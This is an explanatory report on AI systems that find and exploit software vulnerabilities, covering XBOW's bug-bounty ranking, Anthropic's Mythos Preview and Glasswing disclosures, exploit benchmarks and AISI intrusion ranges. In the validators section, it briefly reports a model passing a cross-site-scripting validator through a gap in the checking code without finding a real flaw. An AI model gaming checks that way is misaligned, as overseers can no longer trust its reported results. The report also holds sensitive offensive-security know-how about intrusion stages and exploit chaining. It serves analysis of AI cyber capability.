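Unlike most intruders, the finalists also had the source code, a working copy of the program and a harness that passed input to it. No defenders were watching, so a system could crash a program thousands of times without risk, whereas an intruder who did that to a live server would probably be noticed. A high score is therefore evidence that a system can find new flaws, but almost no evidence that it can carry out reconnaissance, lateral movement or the rest of an intrusion.

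The seven systems still matter to attackers, who can download them and ignore the parts that write patches. Zhang and colleagues list automated exploit generation among the possible misuses of the finalists' designs, and left the details of the real flaws out of their published data.

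## What does it mean that an AI led a bug-bounty ranking?

In June 2025 the bug-hunting system XBOW took first place in the US ranking of HackerOne, a website where companies invite outsiders to report flaws in their software. This is good evidence that an AI can find many real flaws in live websites without seeing their source code, which the systems in DARPA's contest were given. It is much weaker evidence that XBOW was better than the best human hackers, because the ranking adds up points over many reports and most of XBOW's reports described flaws of medium severity or below.

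### How the ranking works

A bug bounty programme pays outsiders for valid vulnerability reports. HackerOne runs these programmes for companies, along with disclosure programmes, which accept reports without offering a bounty. Suppose the print shop opens a bounty programme and a hacker reports the missing length check. The shop first triages the report, which means confirming that the problem is genuine. It then fixes the flaw and marks the report resolved.

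According to HackerOne's help page *Reputation*, a researcher earns 7 points for an accepted report. A bounty adds 10, 15, 25 or 50 points, depending on how it compares with that programme's average. The researcher earns nothing for a report that the company finds informative, loses 5 points for one it judges not applicable, and loses 10 for spam. A duplicate of someone else's report usually earns 2 points or none.

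One report with a top bounty is worth 57 points, while four with the smallest bounties are together worth 68, so someone who finds many minor flaws can outrank someone who finds a few serious ones. Points rise only roughly with difficulty, because a payment that is large for a small firm earns as many points as one that is large for a bank.

HackerOne conceded in *Expanding Reputation* that quantity sometimes obscured quality in its points system, so it introduced two averages. Signal is the average number of points per report, and Impact is the average per bounty, on a scale from 0 to 50. CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* gives XBOW a score of around 17, presumably its Impact, just above the 15 points for a medium bounty.

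### Which ranking, and when?

XBOW is also the name of the company behind the system, a start-up that Oege de Moor, formerly of GitHub, founded in January 2024. HackerOne's co-founder Michiel Prins confirmed that the system led the US ranking by reputation, according to The Star's *One of the best hackers in the US is an AI bot* (2025), a Bloomberg story. TechSpot put its score nearly 25% above its closest human competitor's. The lead was for the second quarter of 2025. Hackers appear in a country's ranking only after choosing that country in their profile, according to HackerOne's *Leaderboards*.

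The claim to a global lead is less clear. Waisman (2025), XBOW's head of security, wrote in *XBOW on HackerOne* on 18 August that the system had reached first place globally "in Q2". Waisman dated this to just before the Black Hat security conference in August, but the second quarter had ended on 30 June. Late decisions on spring reports may have moved XBOW up after that. In a later press release, XBOW dated the global lead to June, but in its announcement that month it had claimed only the US lead.

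During this period, on 5 August, HackerOne also began to rank individuals separately from what its *Hacking in the Age of AI* calls "AI-powered collectives", after complaints about comparing a funded company with single people. Waisman didn't specify whether XBOW had led the old combined ranking or the new one for collectives. HackerOne confirmed that XBOW led the US ranking, but the claim that it led the global ranking comes only from XBOW.

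### From a list of targets to a report

XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* describes how the company chose its targets. HackerOne lists hundreds of thousands of possible targets, and each programme has rules about what outsiders may test. XBOW used language models and some manual curation to turn those rules into a database of permitted websites. This didn't always work, and one programme removed XBOW because its rules banned automatic scanners.

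The company's software then scored each site on features such as login forms, firewalls and the number of places where a visitor could send data. Large companies often run several copies of the same site, so the software compared pages and screenshots to group the copies. This let the agents concentrate on distinct sites that were worth attacking.

An agent started from a web address and sometimes login details, and according to de Moor, it needed nothing more from a person until it reported its exploits. XBOW could scan thousands of web applications at once, with a time limit on each task. If a task took more than 100 attempts, engineers treated this as a sign that the system needed adjusting.

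### Validators

An agent that reported a flaw had to give evidence to a validator, a separate program that checked the claim. This check matters because flaws are rare. Suppose an agent examines 10,000 pages of the print shop's website, only one page has a flaw, and the agent judges each page correctly 99% of the time. It will probably notice the faulty page but will also flag about 100 sound ones, so only about 1% of its alarms will be real. Dolan-Gavitt (2025), in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, used the same arithmetic to explain why XBOW did not simply let a language model decide whether a flaw was real.

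Most of the validators he described were deterministic, meaning they were ordinary code with fixed rules. One tests for cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in other visitors' browsers. If the print shop displays captions without checking them, someone could hide a small program in a caption that would run whenever a customer viewed the photograph. The validator opens the page in an automated browser and checks whether the program ran. For some database flaws, the agent supplies two requests that should delay the database by different amounts. The validator sends both and measures the delays.

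Validators also make mistakes. Dolan-Gavitt described three cases in which a model passed the cross-site scripting validator through a gap in the checking code, without finding a real flaw. Checking for a planted secret is harder to cheat but usually requires the target's cooperation. Validators of this kind also can't detect whether the owner intended the behavior they flag. Some home storage devices, for example, deliberately let their users read every file. Dolan-Gavitt promised zero false positives in his title, but de Moor told CyberScoop that the rate was between 0 and 10%, depending on the type of flaw. According to XBOW's own post, some validators did use a language model.

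HackerOne required XBOW's security team to review each finding before submission. A commenter in a Hacker News discussion, copied on Frontpage, asked how many findings the reviewers had discarded. XBOW's post gives no figure, so the system's accuracy before human review is unknown. Mayoral-Vilches, who develops a rival open-source tool, objected in the same discussion that people had also designed the system, built its attack tools and guided its decision logic.

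People reviewed XBOW's findings only after the agent had tried the exploits on live websites, and nobody seems to have approved the individual attempts. The company's phrase "no human input" is fair for this stage of the work, but people still decided which targets the system could test and which findings to report.

### What happened to 1,060 reports?

XBOW submitted nearly 1,060 reports and published these outcomes, which add up to 1,044:

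| Outcome | Reports | Share of 1,044 |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | 12% |
| Triaged | 303 | 29% |
| Duplicate | 208 | 20% |
| Informative | 209 | 20% |
| Not applicable | 36 | 3% |
| New or awaiting review | 158 | 15% |

Companies had accepted 433 reports as valid, by resolving or triaging them. That is 41% of the total, or 49% of the 886 they had decided on. Most duplicates probably described real flaws that someone else had reported first, and counting them as valid would raise the 49% to 72%. The 41% is the better measure of how many new flaws XBOW is known to have contributed, while the 72% is closer to how often its findings were real.

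Either figure contradicts the company's statement, in the same post, that programme owners had confirmed "every submission". XBOW points out that many of the informative reports broke a programme's rules, for instance because the flaw was in another firm's product. The rules seem to matter a great deal. A commenter on the Hacker News thread *XBOW, an autonomous penetration tester, has reached the top spot on HackerOne* counted 22 of 24 closed reports at Disney as valid, but only 3 of 43 at AT&T.

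The points system penalized these rejections only lightly. The 433 accepted reports could have earned XBOW about 3,000 points even without bounties. The 209 reports marked informative lost it no points, and the 36 marked not applicable lost it at most 180.

XBOW also published severity ratings for its reports from the previous 90 days: 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. About two thirds were medium or low. These 885 ratings cannot all belong to confirmed flaws, since companies had accepted only 433 reports in total. Even if every duplicate and undecided report had a rating, companies must have called at least 70 or so of the rated reports informative or not applicable. So it would be wrong to say that XBOW found 54 critical vulnerabilities.

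Dolan-Gavitt is a professor at New York University, and NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* gives a different total for XBOW, 285 vulnerabilities, without dating or defining it. The figure matches none of XBOW's own counts, including the separate 174 flaws it reported in open-source software. The 285 may be an earlier count of accepted reports, but this is a guess. The 433 is more useful because XBOW published the breakdown behind it.

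Even the larger figure is a small share of the reports HackerOne handles. Autonomous agents submitted just over 560 valid reports, according to BetaNews' *The rise of the ‘bionic hacker’*, which summarises the platform's annual report. HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report 2025/2026* (2025) appears to put all valid reports in the year to June 2025 at about 84,900, so the agents' share was about 0.7%.

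### 28 minutes against 40 hours

XBOW had already compared its system with people in 2024. It had security firms write 104 new web-hacking tasks, each with a hidden secret that proved the task had been solved, and hired five professional testers. The best tester, Federico Muttis, who had over 20 years of experience, solved 85% of the tasks, as did XBOW's system. XBOW reported that the testers needed 40 hours and its system 28 minutes.

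The AI was clearly much faster, but 40 hours was the testers' time limit, so the comparison doesn't show how long each solution took them. XBOW also didn't report how many agents it ran at once or what they cost. Muttis did better than the AI on the hardest tasks, while the AI beat everyone on the easy and medium ones. The next-best tester solved only 59%, so the result depends heavily on which human the AI is compared with.

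Because the tasks were new, the system could not have memorised their solutions. XBOW (2024) reports that it did no worse on them than on older, public exercises, of which it solved 75%. But every task had a solution, and the company that sold the system designed, ran and reported the test. Some tasks may also have revealed too much about their solutions. Keygraph's *Achieving 96.15% Success on a Hint-Free, Source-Aware XBOW Benchmark* describes removing hints from the tasks before testing Keygraph's own rival tool, which solved 100 of the 104. That tool had the source code, so its score isn't comparable with XBOW's.

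### Were the flaws easy?

A critic in the Hacker News discussion argued that most HackerOne programmes pay little and don't attract top researchers, so leading the ranking did not make XBOW the best bug hunter in the country. Amélie Koran, a security specialist who has worked for Walmart and the US government, told CyberScoop that the flaws were mostly "surface material". Casey Ellis, who founded the rival platform Bugcrowd, said that such systems find flaws that are easy to test for and confirm automatically. Validators also work best on such flaws.

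De Moor disagreed and promised more complex examples. The company pointed to a previously unknown flaw in GlobalProtect, Palo Alto Networks' remote-access product, that affected more than 2,000 machines. Dolan-Gavitt replied to the forum's critics that many of the flaws were critical, and that cross-site scripting appeared so often because it is common.

But de Moor also said that, on a medical website, people had to tell XBOW that prescriptions were private, and it did not distinguish between a doctor, who may see many patients' prescriptions, and a patient, who must not see another patient's. Dolan-Gavitt's talk included a roughly similar access-control flaw in the project-management program Redmine, but people had first planted secrets by hand so that the system could detect a success.

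The critics seem mostly right about the kind of flaw, since XBOW's own ratings are concentrated at medium severity. But their criticism is less reassuring about attackers, because a bounty hunter competes for flaws that others have missed, while a criminal can try thousands of websites and needs only a few to have an easy flaw. The critic who doubted the ranking also called the result important, because the internet has many simple bugs that experts don't want to spend time on. Cost was still an obstacle in 2025, when XBOW earned less in bounties than it spent running the system.

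### False reports and curl

Without a validator, a language model can produce convincing reports of flaws that don't exist, and the software's maintainers have to check them. The best-documented case is curl, the data-transfer program. In *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*, its lead developer, Stenberg, describes reports that contained made-up function names or presented ordinary code as dangerous. Fewer than one report in twenty was valid before he closed the bounty.

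Curl stopped paying bug bounties at the end of January 2026, after nearly seven years. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the notice in which the project blamed "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems. Most AI-generated reports were nonsense, according to etn.se's interview with Stenberg, *cURL removes bug bounties*. But he also knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to a passage from the interview quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties* (Tsai, 2026).

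The reports soon improved. Curl returned to HackerOne in March, and in April Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that junk reports were no longer a problem, although reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. According to daily.dev's summary of the post, also titled *High-Quality Chaos*, about 15–16% of reports now described confirmed vulnerabilities, and nearly all showed signs of AI help. When asked what curl had changed, Stenberg (posting as bagder) replied that the tools had changed, not curl. Ending the payments may also have helped by discouraging people who wanted quick money, but it doesn't explain why so many more good reports arrived.

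By May curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg quoted in *The pressure* (Willison, 2026). At a confirmation rate of 15%, that is more than 50 vulnerabilities a year, which fits daily.dev's estimate of close to 50 CVEs for curl in 2026. The reports were long and detailed, and Stenberg was working more than ever. Better tools had replaced the many false reports with an even larger number of plausible ones, but most of these still did not describe a confirmed vulnerability.

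### AI entrants in 2026

According to Prins in *What We’ve Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity*, HackerOne has admitted autonomous systems under special rules since February 2025. XBOW stopped pursuing the ranking that August to concentrate on testing customers' software before release, and has since also tested newer AI models. XBOW's first place in the US ranking for one quarter of 2025 is still the best-documented placing by an AI. Deciding which entrants count as AI is also getting harder, since 70% of the researchers in HackerOne's 2025 survey used AI tools.

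Most public information about newer autonomous systems comes from people who build or sell them, and the results they report differ widely. In *We brought AI Pentests to DEF CON. Here's what practitioners actually said*, the vendor Pentest-Tools.com claims zero false positives and confirmed finds at PepsiCo and the US Department of War. PentesterLab (2026) describes another bug-hunting agent whose raw findings were about 80% false. A second agent assigned to disprove them reduced this only to about 60%, which supports Dolan-Gavitt's view that a language model is a poor judge of such findings.

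The biggest improvement to that agent came from keeping it logged in to the websites it was testing. It then began to find access-control flaws, such as one user being able to open another's records. XBOW had struggled with this kind of flaw a year earlier, so some flaws that were hard for AI systems to find may already be getting easier.

Some projects have responded by restricting who can report. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, requires a minimum Signal score from established reporters on HackerOne but lets newcomers send a limited number of reports. HackerOne says submissions are up 76% and the number of unresolved critical flaws has grown 25-fold, so companies are falling behind on repairs even when the reports are good.

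## How many vulnerabilities did AI systems find in 2026, and how many could they exploit?

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's models had found 37,966 suspected vulnerabilities in open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed about a sixth of them and judged 6,009 to be real, and Anthropic knew of patches for 629. These counts don't show how many of the flaws the models could exploit, but in separate tests Claude Mythos Preview wrote working exploits far more often than Anthropic's earlier models did.

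### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because it considered the model too good at finding and exploiting flaws. It instead gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, through a programme announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026). They were to search their own software and open-source code for flaws before attackers had similar models.

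Anthropic used the simple scaffold described earlier for its own searches. To save effort, the model first rated every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defined constants would get a 1, while one that handled data from the internet, like the print shop's caption reader, would get a 5. The agents started with the highest-rated files.

Carlini and colleagues described several of the results, including these three:

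| Software | Age of the flaw | What an attacker could do | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security | 27 years | Crash a machine over the network | 1,000 runs, under $20,000 |
| FFmpeg, a library that processes video | 16 years | Crash the program with a crafted video | Several hundred runs, about $10,000 |
| FreeBSD, another operating system | 17 years | Take full control of certain file servers, without a password | Several hours, no cost given |

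The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which of the thousand runs would succeed. The $20,000 total is therefore a fairer measure of the cost of finding the flaw, although it also paid for several dozen other findings.

Automated testing tools had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without catching the flaw, according to Anthropic. They missed it because it appears only with a very unusual video frame. With the SQLite flaw that Big Sleep found, by contrast, the fuzzers had never run the faulty code. Carlini and colleagues did not consider the FFmpeg flaw critical and thought it would be hard to exploit.

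The FreeBSD case is the strongest evidence of exploitation among the three. Mythos Preview found the flaw and wrote a working exploit with no human help after the first request. An outside firm had already shown that the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance. The target was easier than most because the usual protections against this kind of memory error did not cover that code.

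Results on the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, were more mixed. Mythos Preview found memory errors that an attacker could trigger over a network, but couldn't exploit any of them, even after several thousand scans. It did better when it already had an ordinary account on the machine, gaining full control in nearly a dozen cases by chaining two to four flaws.

Carlini and colleagues also gave the model a list of 100 known Linux flaws (n-days). It picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. Because the flaws were already known, and the model referred to published exploit walkthroughs in a few cases, the result is weaker evidence of original work. It is still relevant to real attacks, since many machines run unpatched software.

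### How 1,094 flaws became "nearly 3,900"

Anthropic's initial update on *Project Glasswing*, dated 22 May 2026, reported 23,019 suspected flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model rated 6,202 of these as high or critical. Human reviewers, mostly at six independent security firms, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical.

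Anthropic then applied the 62.4% to all 6,202, which gives about 3,870, and concluded that it was on track to have found "nearly 3,900" serious flaws. This estimate assumes that serious flaws were as common among the 4,450 that nobody had assessed as among the 1,752 that people had.

It is doubtful that the remaining findings would be confirmed at the same rate, because Anthropic did not describe the assessed flaws as a random sample, and its policy was to send the most severe findings for review first. If reviewers saw findings rated critical before those rated high, a smaller share of the rest would probably be confirmed. At half the rate for the assessed flaws, the remaining 4,450 would add about 1,390 serious flaws, for a total of roughly 2,500.

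An earlier, smaller sample had overstated how often reviewers agreed with the model's severity ratings. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported exact agreement in 89% of 198 reports, and suggested on that basis that thousands more of the model's high and critical ratings were probably right. By May, reviewers had confirmed only 69% of the real flaws in the larger sample as high or critical, so exact agreement was at most 69%.

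Maintainers' severity ratings are lower still. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared ratings for the security firm VulnCheck in September. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers therefore agreed with at most 56% of Claude's high and critical ratings. Applying that share and the 90.6% of findings that were real would reduce the projection to about 3,150 at most, though this is only a rough check because the samples differ.

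Anthropic's projection may also miss some serious flaws, because it assumes that none of the nearly 17,000 suspected flaws the model rated medium or low is serious. If the model underrated 3% of them, that would add about 500 to the total. A few thousand serious flaws is a reasonable estimate, but 3,900 is more precise than the evidence allows and is probably too high.

Glasswing's partners reported much larger numbers for their own software. Anthropic put their combined total at more than ten thousand high or critical flaws after one month. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 high or critical ones, and considered the model's false-positive rate better than human testers'. The update gives no breakdown for most partners, so outsiders can't check the total as they can the open-source figures. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing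 partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that the partners' agreements also originally included confidentiality terms, which Anthropic loosened in May.

### The count by November

Anthropic had promised in April to report within 90 days on what it had learned and which flaws had been fixed. The May update came on day 45, and no separate July report seems to have followed. The fullest later source is a dashboard on which Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals. An Oracle engineer copied the May figures to a security mailing list (Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*), which makes a comparison possible:

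| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The totals include finds by other Claude models. The glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a suspected flaw as any distinct crash or hypothesis that a model produced, so the 37,966 suspected flaws may include some that are not vulnerabilities. Even the 5,087 reported flaws include 3,225 that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers without a check by an outside firm. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure than the number of findings its reviewers confirmed, but patches take time, so the patch count of 629 is a low estimate of the number of real flaws.

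VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower number of fixes, 217, based on Anthropic's ledger, a public list with one entry for each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. VulnCheck counted another 4,866 entries marked as disclosed. The total is 5,083, four fewer than the dashboard counts as reported, so the other 400 or so patched flaws are probably in the ledger but still marked as disclosed. Anthropic's pages don't explain why the two counts of fixes differ.

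VulnCheck also found 1,654 ledger entries marked as duplicates, which Anthropic's glossary defines as the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck instead took them as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. Duplicates make up more than a fifth of the ledger, so the headline figure of 37,966 may also count some flaws more than once.

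The firms that reviewed 6,376 findings judged 94.2% of them real, but this rate includes duplicates and flaws that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, for instance because they affect code that attackers can't normally reach. Maintainers can be much stricter. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports from Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were confirmed as low severity. VulnCheck lists the other nine as undecided, so at most 15 of the 34 will count as vulnerabilities.

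Curl is a single, unusually well-tested project, so its rejection rate shouldn't be applied to all 680. But it shows that a security firm and a maintainer can reach very different totals from similar reports, a difference that matters more as human review falls behind. Anthropic said in October that its capacity to validate findings was the bottleneck, and it launched a scanner that lets maintainers request reports and check them themselves.

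Attackers had used two of the 442 CVEs that VulnCheck could attribute to Anthropic. VulnCheck treats this as evidence that the flaws were not dangerous. But Anthropic reports flaws privately so that maintainers can fix them before attackers learn of them, and if this works, attackers should use few of them. The low number is therefore little evidence of what an attacker could have done by finding the same flaws first.

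### Two different Firefox results

Mozilla, Firefox's developer, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's May update. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The count is good evidence that the model can find flaws, since Mozilla decided what to fix. The update doesn't compare how much time or computing Mozilla spent on the two searches, so the increase may not be due entirely to the model.

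In Anthropic's own test, Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits, compared with two for Opus 4.6. Carlini and colleagues ran the test on flaws that Opus 4.6 had already found in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147. Mythos Preview gained partial control of the processor's state in 29 further attempts.

Mozilla had patched all of these flaws in Firefox 148. The models attacked a test program that imitated part of Firefox but lacked the browser's outer defences, including the sandbox that normally confines web pages. A working exploit in this test would therefore not by itself have taken over an ordinary user's computer. The 181 counts successful attempts rather than different flaws. It is strong evidence of a large improvement between the two models, but it doesn't show how often Mythos Preview could break into a complete browser.

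Carlini and colleagues report that the model separately wrote exploits that got past the defences of complete browsers, including one that chained four flaws, but they withheld the details.

### Testing exploitation with known flaws

Two academic benchmarks published in May 2026 allow a more careful comparison. Both give the model a known flaw, so they measure how well it can exploit a flaw without also testing whether it can find one.

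*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests agents on 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. It leaves V8's standard defences on, including the engine's own sandbox, which isolates the memory that a web page's code can use. For each flaw, the agent receives a description, the source code and the patch that fixed the flaw.

ExploitBench awards up to 16 marks in five tiers, whereas most earlier tests counted a crash as success. An agent has to reach the faulty code, trigger the flaw, read or change memory inside the sandbox, do the same outside it, and finally run code of its own choosing. Ordinary software checks each step, partly by planting random values that the agent could learn only by reading the memory. Every model gets 300 turns, each made up of one round of thinking and one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley limited turns rather than time or money because models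 differ so much in speed and price.

Mythos Preview exploited 18 of the 41 flaws in the main test to run code of its choosing. None of the eight publicly available models did this. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came closest, escaping the sandbox on one flaw, but it completed the attack only when it used OpenAI's own agent software. Cheng and colleagues give Mythos Preview's total as 21 because they include a second set of runs in which the system prompted the model to keep going or to finish in time. They also list GPT-5.5's score with OpenAI's software as two flaws.

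The public models could usually reach the faulty code and often crash the program, but most got no further. A benchmark that counted crashes would have shown much less difference between the models, which supports the distinction made at the start between finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them.

*ExploitGym* is broader, with 898 flaws from ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The agent starts with an input that triggers the flaw and has two hours to turn it into an exploit that retrieves a secret. A second AI agent then checks whether the exploit used the intended flaw. For the main test, the researchers turned off the software's standard defences and used special access programmes that disabled the models' safeguards against misuse.

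| Model | All 898 flaws | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 107 | 38 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 71 | 27 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 38 | 15 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The best model exploited only 17% of the flaws, although some of the rest may not be exploitable. Turning the defences on reduced success rates substantially, but not to zero. Opus 4.7 may have scored low partly because it gave up, since it spent an average of only 14 minutes per task.

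GPT-5.5 was much closer to Mythos Preview on ExploitGym than on ExploitBench, and it exploited nearly twice as many Linux kernel flaws as Mythos Preview did. The gap was probably smaller because ExploitGym's main test turned off the V8 sandbox, which only Mythos Preview could reliably escape in ExploitBench. Mythos Preview's biggest advantage was therefore in getting past strong defences, at least in browsers.

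A successful GPT-5.5 run cost about $23 on average. The whole test, including failed runs, cost about $31,000, or roughly $260 per working exploit. A real attacker's costs would be higher, because they would also have to get past the defences that the test removed.

Cheng and colleagues ran a third test in which the model had to both find and exploit the flaw. The targets were 12 smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, which real attackers had exploited in 2026. Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 within eight tries each and took a simulated $35 million, about $15 million more than the next model. But with only 12 targets, a few contracts holding large sums can dominate the total, and Anthropic helped design the test and ran it.

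The scores on all three tests are from May, so they don't include Claude Mythos 5, the successor that Anthropic had made available to security teams by August.

### Could other models find the same flaws?

The security technologist Bruce Schneier thinks the press repeated Anthropic's claims too readily. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he wrote that the common belief that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities is "just not true". He also objected that Anthropic withheld details and asked readers to trust it.

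*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence for a similar view. Someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned curl for Stenberg and sent him a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, he reported that one was a low-severity vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms. Other AI tools, including OpenAI's Codex Security, had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl and probably a dozen or more CVEs over the previous eight to ten months. He concluded that the excitement about Mythos Preview was "primarily marketing".

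Those tools had examined curl before the model did, and Stenberg acknowledged that the easier bugs were already gone and that the model might do better on other software. Many in the industry also attributed the result to curl's strong security, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability*. A fair comparison would require running each tool on the same version of the code, before anyone had fixed the bugs the others found.

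Anthropic compared its models Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview by running both once from each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source programs. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 of the less serious kinds of crash, and Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview also gained full control of the program's execution, a much more serious result, on ten targets, while Opus 4.6 did so on none.

This suggests that the sceptics are partly right. Mythos Preview seems to have been better at finding flaws, but perhaps only twice as good on that test, and Anthropic agrees that publicly available models can find large numbers of them. Its advantage in exploitation was much greater. Stenberg's experience with curl is little evidence of how well the model exploits flaws, because the report he received came from a search for them.

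Showing a smaller model the faulty function and asking it to spot the flaw would test whether it can recognise the flaw, but not whether it can find the right function among thousands. The tester would also need to show it many sound functions, because a model that calls every function dangerous would pass the first test but be useless in practice.

The criticism that Anthropic chose its own examples was strongest in April, when Anthropic had described only a few flaws and published fingerprints of documents for many others. A fingerprint proves that a document existed on a certain date, but not that it describes a real flaw. In June VulnCheck noted that even the FreeBSD flaw, the main public example, was missing from the ledger. Anthropic's dashboard now lists that flaw and dozens of others, including some in the Linux kernel and the encryption software OpenSSL.

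Outsiders can therefore check many of the finds, but they still can't calculate a success rate for the whole search or determine how many of the flaws Mythos Preview could exploit. Independent testing should become easier, since in October Anthropic began letting qualifying security professionals apply for access to its Mythos models. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models this capable to be widely available within six to twelve months.

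## Can an AI agent complete a whole intrusion in a test?

Yes, AI agents can complete a whole intrusion on simulated networks that nobody is defending. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had finished a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which no model had done before. By December two OpenAI models had broken into a better-protected network in every run they completed. It remains unclear how well these models would do against a security team that was looking for them.

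### What a range adds

ExploitGym and ExploitBench test a single skill, as do most capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. On a cyber range, the agent has to work out its own route through several machines. In the print shop example, producing the crafted photograph would be enough to pass an exploit benchmark, but on a range the agent would have to retrieve the customer database.

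Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute moved from public capture-the-flag exercises to its own networks because the exercises were unrealistic and fairly simple, and represented defensive monitoring poorly.

### The Last Ones

AISI called its first corporate range "The Last Ones". The agent starts with access to the network and has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and includes stealing passwords, moving between machines and taking apart a program to learn how it works. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

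The agent is a simple loop with the tools of Kali Linux, a version of Linux for security testing. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. That is far more than a model can process at once, so the software summarizes earlier work as the run goes on.

In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished. A few weeks later, AISI tested a later version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

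Ten runs per version are too few to compare the two versions of Mythos Preview closely. If both were equally good and nine of the twenty runs succeeded, the newer version would get six or more of the nine successes by chance about 18% of the time.

The second range is better evidence that the newer version had improved. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes this range, Cooling Tower, as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical machinery. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed it. That version got stuck in the office part of the network, so its failure showed little about its skill with industrial equipment. The newer version finished in 3 of 10 attempts.

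By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 could nearly complete The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, so downloadable models were about seven months behind the leaders on this test. A full-length run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another downloadable model.

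### How reliable is each step?

If every step has the same independent chance of success, p, and one failure ends the run, the chance of finishing all 32 steps is p³². A completion rate of 3 in 10 implies that p is about 96.3% (the 32nd root of 0.3), and a rate of 6 in 10 implies about 98.4%. Under these assumptions, reducing the failure rate per step from 3.7% to 1.6% doubles the completion rate. Modest gains in reliability can therefore look like a sudden jump when the test counts only complete intrusions.

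The assumptions don't fit the results very well. With a 96.3% chance of success at each step, an average run would complete about 18 steps, and the unfinished runs would average about 12. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps across all its runs and nearly 18 in the seven it didn't finish. Its failures came later than predicted, probably because a few of the later steps are much harder than the rest.

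The independence assumption also fails because agents can retry. If a single try succeeds half the time and the agent gets five independent tries at each step, it would pass each step 96.9% of the time and finish all 32 steps in 36% of runs. So the 96.3% can't be read as the accuracy of individual actions, which could be far lower.

Retries help much less when the agent lacks a skill or has misunderstood the network, because each try will probably fail for the same reason. Steps also affect one another. A password found early can make several later steps easy, while a long struggle with one machine uses up tokens needed for the next. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the 100-million-token limit, as one would expect if agents use a larger budget to try again or look for another route.

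### Nobody was watching

These ranges had no active defenders or defensive software, and the agent faced no penalty for retrying or for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore wrote that it could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

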